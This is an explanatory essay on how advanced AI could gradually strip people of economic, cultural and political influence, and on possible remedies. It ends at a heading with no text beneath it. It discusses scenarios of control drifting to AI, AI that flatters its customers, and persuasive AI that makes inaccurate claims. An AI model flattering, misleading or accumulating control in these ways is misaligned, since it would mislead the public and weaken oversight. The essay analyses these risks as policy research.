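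The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) compares the worst outcome to the way colonialism devastated indigenous cultures. In this scenario, which Carvalho presents as unlikely, AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A people can lose its way of life to a more productive society even if some of its members survive. The comparison is imperfect, because colonial powers also used violence and took land on purpose.

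States depend on people for money, administration and force. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds that their officers had ordered them to shoot, and the tsar fell within days. An automated security force would obey such an order unless someone designed it to refuse. AI could also advise politicians on which laws to pass, draft those laws and apply them to individual cases. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the result as a techno-bureaucratic state that works well but gives citizens no part in governing it. It also notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before machines could replace most officials and soldiers, governments would still need people.

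### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from oil or another natural resource instead of taxes on its people. Drago and Laine use such states to predict how governments would behave if AI produced most of the wealth.

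Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power. A government that taxes wages earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated, so it builds schools and hospitals. A government that sells oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port, so it has less reason to invest in its citizens. This problem is known as the resource curse, and Drago and Laine call the AI version the intelligence curse. They expect the AI version to be worse because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human officials and soldiers.

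Ancient history offers some support for the idea that technology changes how much rulers need their people. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare which found that bronze weapons favoured a small elite in chariots, because bronze was scarce. Iron was common enough to equip large armies of foot soldiers. After it was introduced, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

Oil states differ a great deal, though. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, when autocrats came to power who would rule them through 2014. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109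 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. The president's circle there kept most of the resource money.

Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which persuaded some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people under advanced AI. A ruler who buys off the public can return to repression later, and surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless.

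*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the analogy by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false, and Oman's health record shows how much a rentier state can improve ordinary lives. Oman is better evidence that people can become more prosperous without gaining political power, since its people gained clinics and schools while the sultan kept control of the government.

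Norway is a harder case for the argument. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norwegians have kept a strong democracy. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that few countries could copy it. Their evidence also supports a more hopeful view, since several of the countries likely to earn most from AI are already democracies.

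However, Norway has always needed its people's work. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still run the ministries and serve in the army. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but no country has yet tested whether democracy survives when the state doesn't need its citizens' work at all. Political scientists also disagree about how far oil causes bad government, since bad government may itself have kept a country from developing other industries and left it dependent on oil.

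### Shifted burdens

One response is to use institutions that still work to repair the ones that don't. The state could tax AI companies and share out the money, or regulate AI-made media that damages public life. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such measures shift the burden from one system to another.

If wages disappeared and the government paid every adult a good income from taxes on AI, the payments would solve poverty but make opposing the government much riskier. A family living on wages can oppose the government and still pay its rent, because its employer does not care how it votes. If the family's income came from the government, officials could delay payments to a rebellious region, raise them before an election or attach conditions to them. Even if officials never did so, people would know that they could and might keep quiet.

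The state would gain this leverage just as it stopped depending on the public. Its money would come from a few AI companies, and AI could do much of its administration and policing. Citizens would therefore need a more trustworthy government but have fewer ways to keep it trustworthy.

Cultural regulation has a similar problem. A government that restricts manipulative AI media has to decide what counts as manipulation, and officials may be tempted to include effective criticism of themselves. The public could rely on independent newspapers, churches and associations to resist such abuse, but these would be competing for attention with the AI-made material that prompted the regulation.

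Private ownership does not avoid the problem completely. If everyone lived on shares instead of government payments, they would still need courts and police to protect their property. Davidson has objected that property already depends on the state. It does, but people who lose their savings today can usually go back to work. If their labour had no market value, an unjust seizure or a change in the tax rules could leave them with nothing.

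Redistribution still makes sense, since people without any income would have even less influence, but the rules for paying the money matter as much as the amount. Davidson also asks why the three systems shouldn't reinforce one another for the better, given that they start out serving people fairly well. They might, if voters used their influence to secure payments and political rights before AI weakened that influence. For this reason, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing taxes on AI use before governments lose their incentive to care for the unemployed.

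### What the labour share can show

Kulveit and colleagues observe that workers' share of national income has stayed roughly stable at 60%. This share would probably fall if the economy came to depend less on human labor. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the United States, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

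The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that workers' share fell by ten points. The 49.6% includes only what employers pay their employees. A self-employed plumber's earnings count as another kind of income, although most people would call them pay for work. Estimates of the labour share near 60% usually add an allowance for such earnings, and may also cover only part of the economy, for example by leaving out government or the rental value of housing.

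The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own series allows a fairer comparison over time. On that measure, labour's share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

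The labor share in the United States has declined, and the assumption that it is a stable 60% no longer holds. AI cannot have caused most of the decline, which began two decades before most people had used a language model. The latest drop was fast, at almost a full point in one quarter, but the share also falls whenever quarterly profits are very strong.

The labour share is also an indirect measure of influence. Income that does not go to workers still goes to people, such as shareholders and landlords. A falling labour share is therefore better evidence that economic power is moving from workers to owners than from humans to machines.

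### Everyone, or everyone except a few

Davidson thinks this distinction undermines the paper's most dramatic conclusion. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems could earn money, competition among huge numbers of copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything they earned above that. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their economic power, but thinks that power would pass to a small group of business executives, officials and owners.

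On this view, all humans lose power only if the small group, perhaps a few dozen people who run the leading companies and states, loses control too. If their AI were aligned, meaning it reliably did what they wanted, it would warn them before they lost power and help them agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

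Kulveit has replied that leaders often control institutions less than their titles suggest. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. An AI that serves the interests of a ministry or company may not serve the person who runs that institution. A leader who keeps humans in charge may also lose to a rival who hands over more decisions to AI. Other leaders might knowingly accept wealth and power for their lifetimes in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

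The example of the monarchy also supports the opposing view, because English kings did not give up their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was beheaded, and James II lost the throne in 1688. People who hold power usually notice when someone is taking it and fight back. A slow transfer to AI would need to avoid provoking that reaction, perhaps by making the leaders richer at each step.

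Davidson describes one version that seems plausible. About 20 companies and several groups of countries compete to build AI that has mild faults but does not seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and sellers lose interest in making AI truthful. People who use the faulty AI most freely gain wealth and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Cautious people keep some control but own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson doubts that this situation would last, because capable AI could help fix its own faults. That depends on whether the faults also affect the repair work and whether people still want them fixed.

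A world run by a few dozen executives and officials would leave almost everyone without influence, just as a world run by AI would. The dispute therefore matters less to most people than it may seem to, and protections against concentrated power are useful in both cases. If Davidson is right, those protections and work on AI alignment deserve most of the effort, and research on how a whole society could drift out of human control is less urgent.

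### Votes and loyal AI advisers

Many people, most obviously pensioners, already have political influence without doing paid work. Governments in rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, and few politicians seeking election propose large cuts. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on holding AI agents liable for harm, argues that humans' protection against disempowerment will be political, because they will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI.

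Pensioners, however, live in a society that still needs most of its other members. Their children pay taxes, staff the police and count the ballots. If a president ignored an election result today, officials might refuse to cooperate and workers might shut down the capital. An AI-run state could continue without those officials and workers. The right to vote would still matter if officials and security systems obeyed the result, so the design of those systems is very important. Voters also need to want protection. Large majorities can pass laws on almost anything, but they often fail to act on problems that experts have described in detail, such as climate change.

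AI could help citizens defend themselves. A loyal AI adviser for each person could read legislation, spot misleading campaigns and negotiate on that person's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, and Davidson thinks they could fix many of the problems with political oversight that the paper describes.

Kulveit doubts that advisers would be enough, because companies and governments would have them too. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human and can make mistakes that another human will catch. In future, the person's cheap AI might face a system that uses thousands of times as much computing power on the case. The company could also run many copies of its AI with one shared aim, while citizens' advisers would all have different instructions. One proposed solution is for the government to give each citizen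 an equally powerful AI representative and have these representatives negotiate under common rules. This would reduce the inequality but would require citizens to trust the government running the system.

Timing is another difficulty. An AI adviser good enough to outmanoeuvre a ministry or a large company would also be good enough to replace most office workers, so people might get effective help only when their economic leverage was already disappearing.

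### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers first measure how much influence people and AI have over economic, cultural and political decisions, and agree on warning signs. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, compared with the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. A rise towards the Saudi level would show that a state depended less on its people, but not that it had begun to neglect them. Norway, for example, has a share of 30% and still looks after its people.

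No single number could capture human influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful say, to 1, where their influence is strong, but acknowledges that any score requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, a society where ten people made every decision could score well on human control and badly on democracy. Useful indicators would probably include practical tests, such as whether a city council can switch off an AI system and still run its services the following week.

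Governments could also limit how much influence AI accumulates. They could require human approval for some decisions and tax AI revenue at rates that rise with its size, while social norms could favour human judgement in certain roles. But a company or country that accepts these limits may fall behind one that doesn't. Drago and Laine make the same point about a basic income that one country funds by taxing AI. International agreements would reduce this disadvantage, but governments would have to negotiate them while competing with each other.

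Other measures would strengthen human control directly, through more robust democratic procedures, AI that people can understand and the loyal advisers already discussed. The most ambitious proposal is to align whole systems. Most alignment research studies how to make one AI do what its user or developer wants. Kulveit and colleagues want research on what happens when millions of people, companies and AI systems interact, since the overall result can be bad even if each AI obeys its owner. Nobody has a working design for aligning whole systems yet. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear which interventions are best and recommends more research.

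Davidson objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than any human government, and keeping humans in charge could be like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions for a family. This is a good reason not to ban such transfers for ever, but a weaker one for making them permanent early on, when people cannot yet check how wise the AI is and could not take power back if they had misjudged it.

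### Safeguards against concentrated political power

Some protections do not need new research. Ownership of AI capital could be spread across many separate funds, because whoever controlled a single national fund could control much of the economy. Citizens could choose which fund managed their share. A constitution could make payments unconditional and let people enforce them in court, so that no minister could cut off a critic. This would protect recipients by limiting the government's discretion, but it would also make it harder to reward useful work or reduce spending in a crisis.

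Limits on automated force would replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers have provided. A legislature could require human officers to authorise arrests and any use of weapons against the public, and require AI in the police and army to refuse illegal orders. Outside inspectors would have to check that nobody had secretly made the systems loyal to one leader. Armies will resist rules that slow them down in a war. A country could accept faster automated defences against foreign attack while keeping stricter rules for policing its own people, because delays in policing don't help a foreign rival.

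Voters need more than the right to vote to keep their influence over the state. An independent body could run elections and audit the AI that counts votes or draws district boundaries. Legislators would need their own technical staff and AI systems, because a parliament that gets all its information from the executive cannot supervise it. They would also need authority over the contracts and computing budgets of government AI, so that they could refuse to renew a system they could no longer control.

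## Improving education, public knowledge and collective decisions

Income policies and limits on automated force address known problems, but a society also has to deal with problems nobody has identified yet. People who favour intervening in culture and public knowledge think the best preparation for these is a population that notices trouble early, can tell good evidence from bad and can agree on what to do.

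The ozone layer is an encouraging example. British scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that spray cans could damage it. In 1985 they reported that much of it was disappearing every spring, and two years later governments signed a treaty to cut the chemicals responsible. The people who set up the instruments had not planned for this problem, but they had kept good records, and enough people trusted those records when they showed something alarming.

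Companies are unlikely to supply enough of this kind of knowledge by themselves. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social scientists, points out that firms designing AI for profit ignore the wider public benefit of information. Someone who learns the truth about the local water supply may warn the neighbours or vote differently, but the firm earns nothing from either. This is a reason for public funding or rules, though it doesn't show which ones would work.

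### Fact-checking and forecasting

A human fact-checker may need a day to trace one claim, and by then most people who will ever see the claim have already seen it. AI can look for the original source in seconds and then answer a reader's particular objections. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI model use evidence to try to talk 2,190 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that low two months later.

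Those participants had agreed to take part in a study, but in everyday life people who distrust a fact-checking tool can ignore it. The social network X tries to address distrust by publishing users' corrections only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful. This makes the corrections harder to dismiss as partisan, but many false posts never receive a correction because the two sides don't agree in time.

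Forecasting tools would help by attaching a probability and a date to each prediction. An AI system might, for example, give a 30% chance that unemployment among young accountants will double within two years. Voters and ministers could later check how often such forecasts had been right and stop listening to advisers with bad records. This only helps if the forecasts are reasonably accurate, which is much harder to achieve for social change than for tomorrow's weather. Even with perfect forecasts, a society would still have to decide how much to sacrifice to protect accountants.

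### An AI mediator

That kind of question calls for deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. A referendum achieves the first two, while a citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation, but only to the few people who take part.

Deliberation can also be very slow. In the early 2000s, Americans began to worry that the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair, for example to healthy old people. After public consultation, officials adopted a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patients praised. The process took 20 years, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026) presents as the one serious flaw in an otherwise successful reform.

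To speed things up, they built an AI system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the top drafts. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised version in the same way. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

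The rule for counting the rankings affects whose views prevail. The system can use the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. Under this method, if the model predicts that three members of a group of five prefer one draft to all the others, that draft wins however much the other two dislike it. For an earlier version, the researchers also considered a rule based only on the views of the most dissatisfied member. This rule protects minorities, but it can let one stubborn person block what everybody else wants.

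The team published its experiments in *Science* in 2024, with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals. More impressively, the process left groups less divided. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more. The team got similar results in a demographically representative British sample, but this replication was not independent because the team had invented the system.

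The system also leaves out much of what makes deliberation useful. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who already know the subject. If participants share a false belief, the system could therefore produce a well-written statement of that belief.

Other critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's observation that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández and Oleart argue that such technology can take the politics out of political questions. For example, tenants and landlords might both endorse a statement that housing should be affordable and that builders need a fair return. They would still disagree about whether to cap rents, and a government that treated the statement as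 a settlement would miss that dispute.

A mediator that can handle thousands of opinions still needs thousands of people to write them and come back to read the drafts. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would make mass participation much easier. But part of the benefit in the 2024 experiments was that people's own positions moved closer together, and citizens have no occasion to reconsider their views if AI representatives do all the deliberating.

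### AI that persuades and misleads

The Habermas Machine picks the draft people are most likely to endorse. With a different target, the same technique can pick the reply most likely to change someone's mind.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with AI changed political opinions in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 AI models. In the treatment groups, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the treatment groups with people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points. In a follow-up to one experiment,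 between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing. Training and instructions mattered more. When the researchers had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop rose from about six points to nine, level with a much larger commercial model. Restricting the biggest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from small political groups. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, so privacy laws would probably not make it much less persuasive.

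The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. It is reassuring that people respond to evidence, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made AI more persuasive made its claims less accurate. When told to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or nearly three a minute, which is faster than almost anyone could check them without another AI.

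Human opponents may not do much to counter persuasive AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts in written conversations.

These experiments probably overstate what AI can do in an election. The participants were paid to talk to the AI, and no opposing campaign was talking to them too. If both sides used such systems, the shifts in opinion might largely cancel out, but voters would still have heard many more false claims. The method used to talk people out of conspiracy theories works just as well for spreading them, so giving the public better AI tools cannot be enough to improve public knowledge. Who instructs the tools and whether users can find out what the instructions are also matter.

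### What AI does to learning

People who know more should be harder to mislead, which is one reason to invest in schools. But students now use AI to do their schoolwork, so it matters whether they still learn from the work.

The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, reviews research relevant to American schools up to the age of 18. The team had collected 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, but only 52 offered strong evidence of cause and effect, and many of the others did not study cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added in the latest update, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and 32 of those met the team's standard for strong evidence.

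Students generally did better when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do the work for them, but neither use reliably improved learning. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay about it, either with AI or with traditional resources. Those with AI knew more immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly used AI to draft the essay wrote better essays while they had access to it, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without it.

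Another study compared text questions with graph questions, which were harder for students to paste into ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, students on an online mathematics platform spent less time on the text questions than on the graph questions. They also did worse on text questions relative to graph questions in supervised tests, which suggests they had been skipping the practice.

Teachers can also delegate too much work to AI. In Turkey, an AI tool for secondary teachers reduced students' motivation even though nobody told the students about it. The teachers mostly used it to generate materials, which they barely revised, and test scores fell among weaker teachers' students.

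Larger trials have not settled the matter. In a five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese high school students, everyone used an AI tutor, but only one group had the order of exercises adapted to each student's behaviour. That group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at an American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The lower grades suggest that this was not just because students worked with the tutor instead, though some may have.

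In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026) says he has become more optimistic after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. He counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, so Deming also looked at the 14 studies whose plans were publicly registered beforehand. Nine of these were positive, almost the same proportion as overall, but with so few studies the match could easily be luck. The count also gives a trial with 24 students the same weight as one with 2,000. Summaries in this field deserve particular suspicion because, as Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, an audit found serious flaws in 39 of them, all of which had reached positive conclusions.

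Walker and colleagues report lasting gains only in follow-ups within about a week of the lesson, and nobody yet knows whether the gains last for years. The argument for schooling as a broad intervention also depends on those gains making people better at judging unfamiliar problems, and on that better judgment improving their collective decisions. The trials mostly tested knowledge of subjects such as science and programming, so they provide very little evidence about either effect.

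### School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

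This cultural adaptation came before good evidence existed. In March, the Stanford team had found no strong studies of student AI tools in American schools, and its November update added only five. Students were already using AI too: *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students said they used it for school. The paper also warns that a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish a study of it, so a district that insisted on proof for each product might never reach a decision.

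A temporary ban is a defensible response to that situation, especially for young children who are still learning to read and write. A main point of the Harvard guidance described in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) is that AI's effects on learning can depend on a child's age and the skills the child is developing. That fits New York's age limit better than a single rule for both six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds.

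The main weakness of these restrictions is enforcement. Deming describes a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam. After the professor announced a supervised final exam, many students dropped the course and the average fell to 49%. Deming argues that an unenforceable ban is unfair to honest students, who fall behind if they obey it. School districts can control what happens in the classroom, but a child with a phone can still use AI for homework. The restrictions are therefore likely to work best if schools also move more of the important work into lessons.

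They could also produce some of the missing evidence. New York's ban ends when students reach high school, so researchers could compare how children's unaided work develops before and after that point, but the district would have to start measuring it now.

### Companions and everyday help

Customs about when to turn to AI are also forming outside schools. Gallup and a research laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland, so local expectations may matter a good deal.

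Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led these young people to AI, AI had made them lonely, or something else explained both. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those with none of the kinds of friendship in the survey stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. That is also only a correlation, but it suggests that a good youth club might do more for some lonely teenagers than a rule about chatbots.

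Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about cause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, an experiment that randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Most participants had used AI mainly to get things done, and some of those who stopped asked other people for help instead. The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have deliberately sought company. Still, the result suggests that people who use an efficient assistant can lose some contact that they would not have thought of as social life.

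One possible custom is to try a task alone, or ask a colleague, before asking AI. Deming recommends something similar to students. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In a trial with 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer by themselves before using the AI found it less credible, which might protect them from its mistakes. Another trial found no significant learning benefit from making students attempt a task before they could use AI.

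Such a custom is also difficult to keep alone. An employee who asks colleagues for help will get little if they are all busy with their own AI assistants. In a survey of 386 experts for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), most respondents said that individual grit would not be enough and wanted institutions to lead. They are right that a norm needs other people to follow it, but they were not a random sample of the public, and people who write about institutions for a living may well overrate them.

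### Who sets the norms

Some organisations are trying to shape these norms deliberately. *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026), written for RadicalxChange, a non-profit that promotes public participation in government, presents a programme called "reverse alignment". It would change institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the programme, and 27 experts set out twelve "grand challenges" for it in the Noema essay on human flourishing. Weyl complains that spending on AI is comparable to spending on building the railways, while spending to help society adapt is minimal.

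The programme's supporters also theorise that institutions take the shape of the leading information technology of their time. Hierarchies such as the Federal Reserve accompanied mass production and central statistics, and the loose committees that set internet standards accompanied computer networks. The supporters conclude that AI calls for institutions that learn continuously. Their examples fit the theory, but many of the most important institutions do not, including courts, parliaments and universities, which have lasted through several such technologies without closely resembling any of them.

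Pope Leo XIV can reach far more people. In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He added that many of the right ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions to put them into practice.

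Leo also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Many people would agree, but some philosophers think that future AI systems might have experiences and deserve protection. If they are right, a norm against AI personhood established now could lead people to mistreat such systems for a long time.

Any attempt to improve culture raises the question of who chooses the values. One answer is to teach people how to weigh evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. This is less controversial than promoting a creed, but parents disagree even about how far children should question doctors, scripture or the parents themselves. Another answer is to let the public decide with the help of an AI mediator, but its designer would decide how much weight a minority gets, so their values would still influence the outcome. Public control over the design would reduce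 that influence but not remove it.

People do not always adopt the norms that religious leaders announce. In 1968 Pope Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in an encyclical, but most Catholics in Europe and North America went on using it. People might also ignore a teaching against AI companions if they found the companions pleasant and useful.

Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on workers, *Rerum Novarum*, had much more influence. It supported trade unions and a living wage, and it inspired Catholic unions and political parties across Europe. But Christian Democratic parties did not lead governments that built large welfare states until after 1945, more than fifty years later. If AI transforms society over several decades, religious teaching and better schools have time to have a similar influence. If the change takes five years, most of the people making the important decisions will already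 have finished school and will have to rely on their existing habits and institutions.

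## Building general resilience and reforming institutions

Some researchers want to make existing institutions, such as courts, ministries and statistical offices, better at noticing problems of any kind, responding to them and recovering, because they doubt that anyone can predict which problems will come. In the 2010s, for example, many forecasters expected machines to replace lorry drivers well before illustrators. That forecast now looks wrong, and a government that had retrained drivers as illustrators because of it would not have helped them.

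Policymakers still get conflicting answers about what to expect from AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, describes three camps in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026). One thinks AI is overrated, another thinks it may become more capable than humans and hard to control, and a third sees it as a powerful technology that people and institutions still direct. A well-run emergency service would be useful whichever camp is right.

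The case for general resilience depends on how confidently the main danger can be predicted. Suppose that exactly one of several equally damaging problems will occur, and that a government can afford only one measure. A targeted measure would halve the damage from one problem and do nothing about the others. A general measure at the same cost would cut the damage by 10% whichever problem occurred. If p is the probability that the targeted problem occurs, the targeted measure reduces expected damage by p × 50%, so it does better only if p is above 20%. Someone who can name the main danger with confidence should therefore prepare for it, but supporters of general resilience think that forecasts of AI's social effects are rarely good enough to allow this.

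### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues supply the most detailed framework. Society can adapt at the last three stages of their chain from AI capability to harm, which are the use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly, defence makes it less likely that the use succeeds, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In symbols,

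expected damage = P(use) × P(harm if used) × damage if harmed.

If three measures each halve one of these terms, expected damage falls by seven eighths, so several mediocre measures can reduce damage more than a single good one. The gain is smaller if the measures tend to fail together.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to elections. The harmful use is making fake recordings of politicians, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters believe something false about a candidate or about when and where to vote. The election result may then differ from what voters want, and people may stop trusting elections. Politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

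To prevent people from using AI to manipulate elections, governments can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that a new account belongs to a human. Regulators can sometimes act quickly. In January 2024, phone calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on automated calls covered AI voices. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, though a fine would do much less to deter a foreign intelligence service.

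Defences include public awareness campaigns, software that detects AI-made media, and digital records of where a photograph came from and who edited it. Such records would not help against a chatbot that persuades people with false claims, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Awareness campaigns could backfire, because a voter who has learned that any recording might be fake is more willing to believe a politician who denies a real one.

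The remedies are impartial investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election. Bernardi and colleagues point to reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. In Malawi, judges annulled the 2019 presidential election after finding widespread irregularities, including tally sheets altered with correction fluid. The challenger won the rerun 13 months after the original vote. Altered tally sheets are physical evidence, but it would be harder to show how many people had changed their votes because of a false recording. Losing candidates would also have a reason to blame such recordings whenever they lost.

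### The adaptation cycle

These measures are only as good as the process for choosing and revising them. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure how well they work.

An electoral commission would start by working out how AI could affect a vote. Reports of large training runs could show where new capabilities were likely to appear, and tests before release could show how well a model imitated voices. After release, the commission could use AI companies' statistics on how people use their products, along with reports of incidents. It would then compare possible responses by cost and how much legitimate speech they restricted. It might try the best ones in local elections, check whether fewer voters believed false recordings, and decide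 whether to expand, change or drop each measure.

Society has completed this cycle before, but slowly. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed, but cars had been killing people for decades by then. Governments also took decades to act on what doctors knew about smoking. Road safety rules are unusually easy to evaluate, because thousands of separate accidents a year quickly show whether a new rule works. By contrast, a country holds a national election only every few years, and AI will have changed before the next one.

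### AI as normal technology

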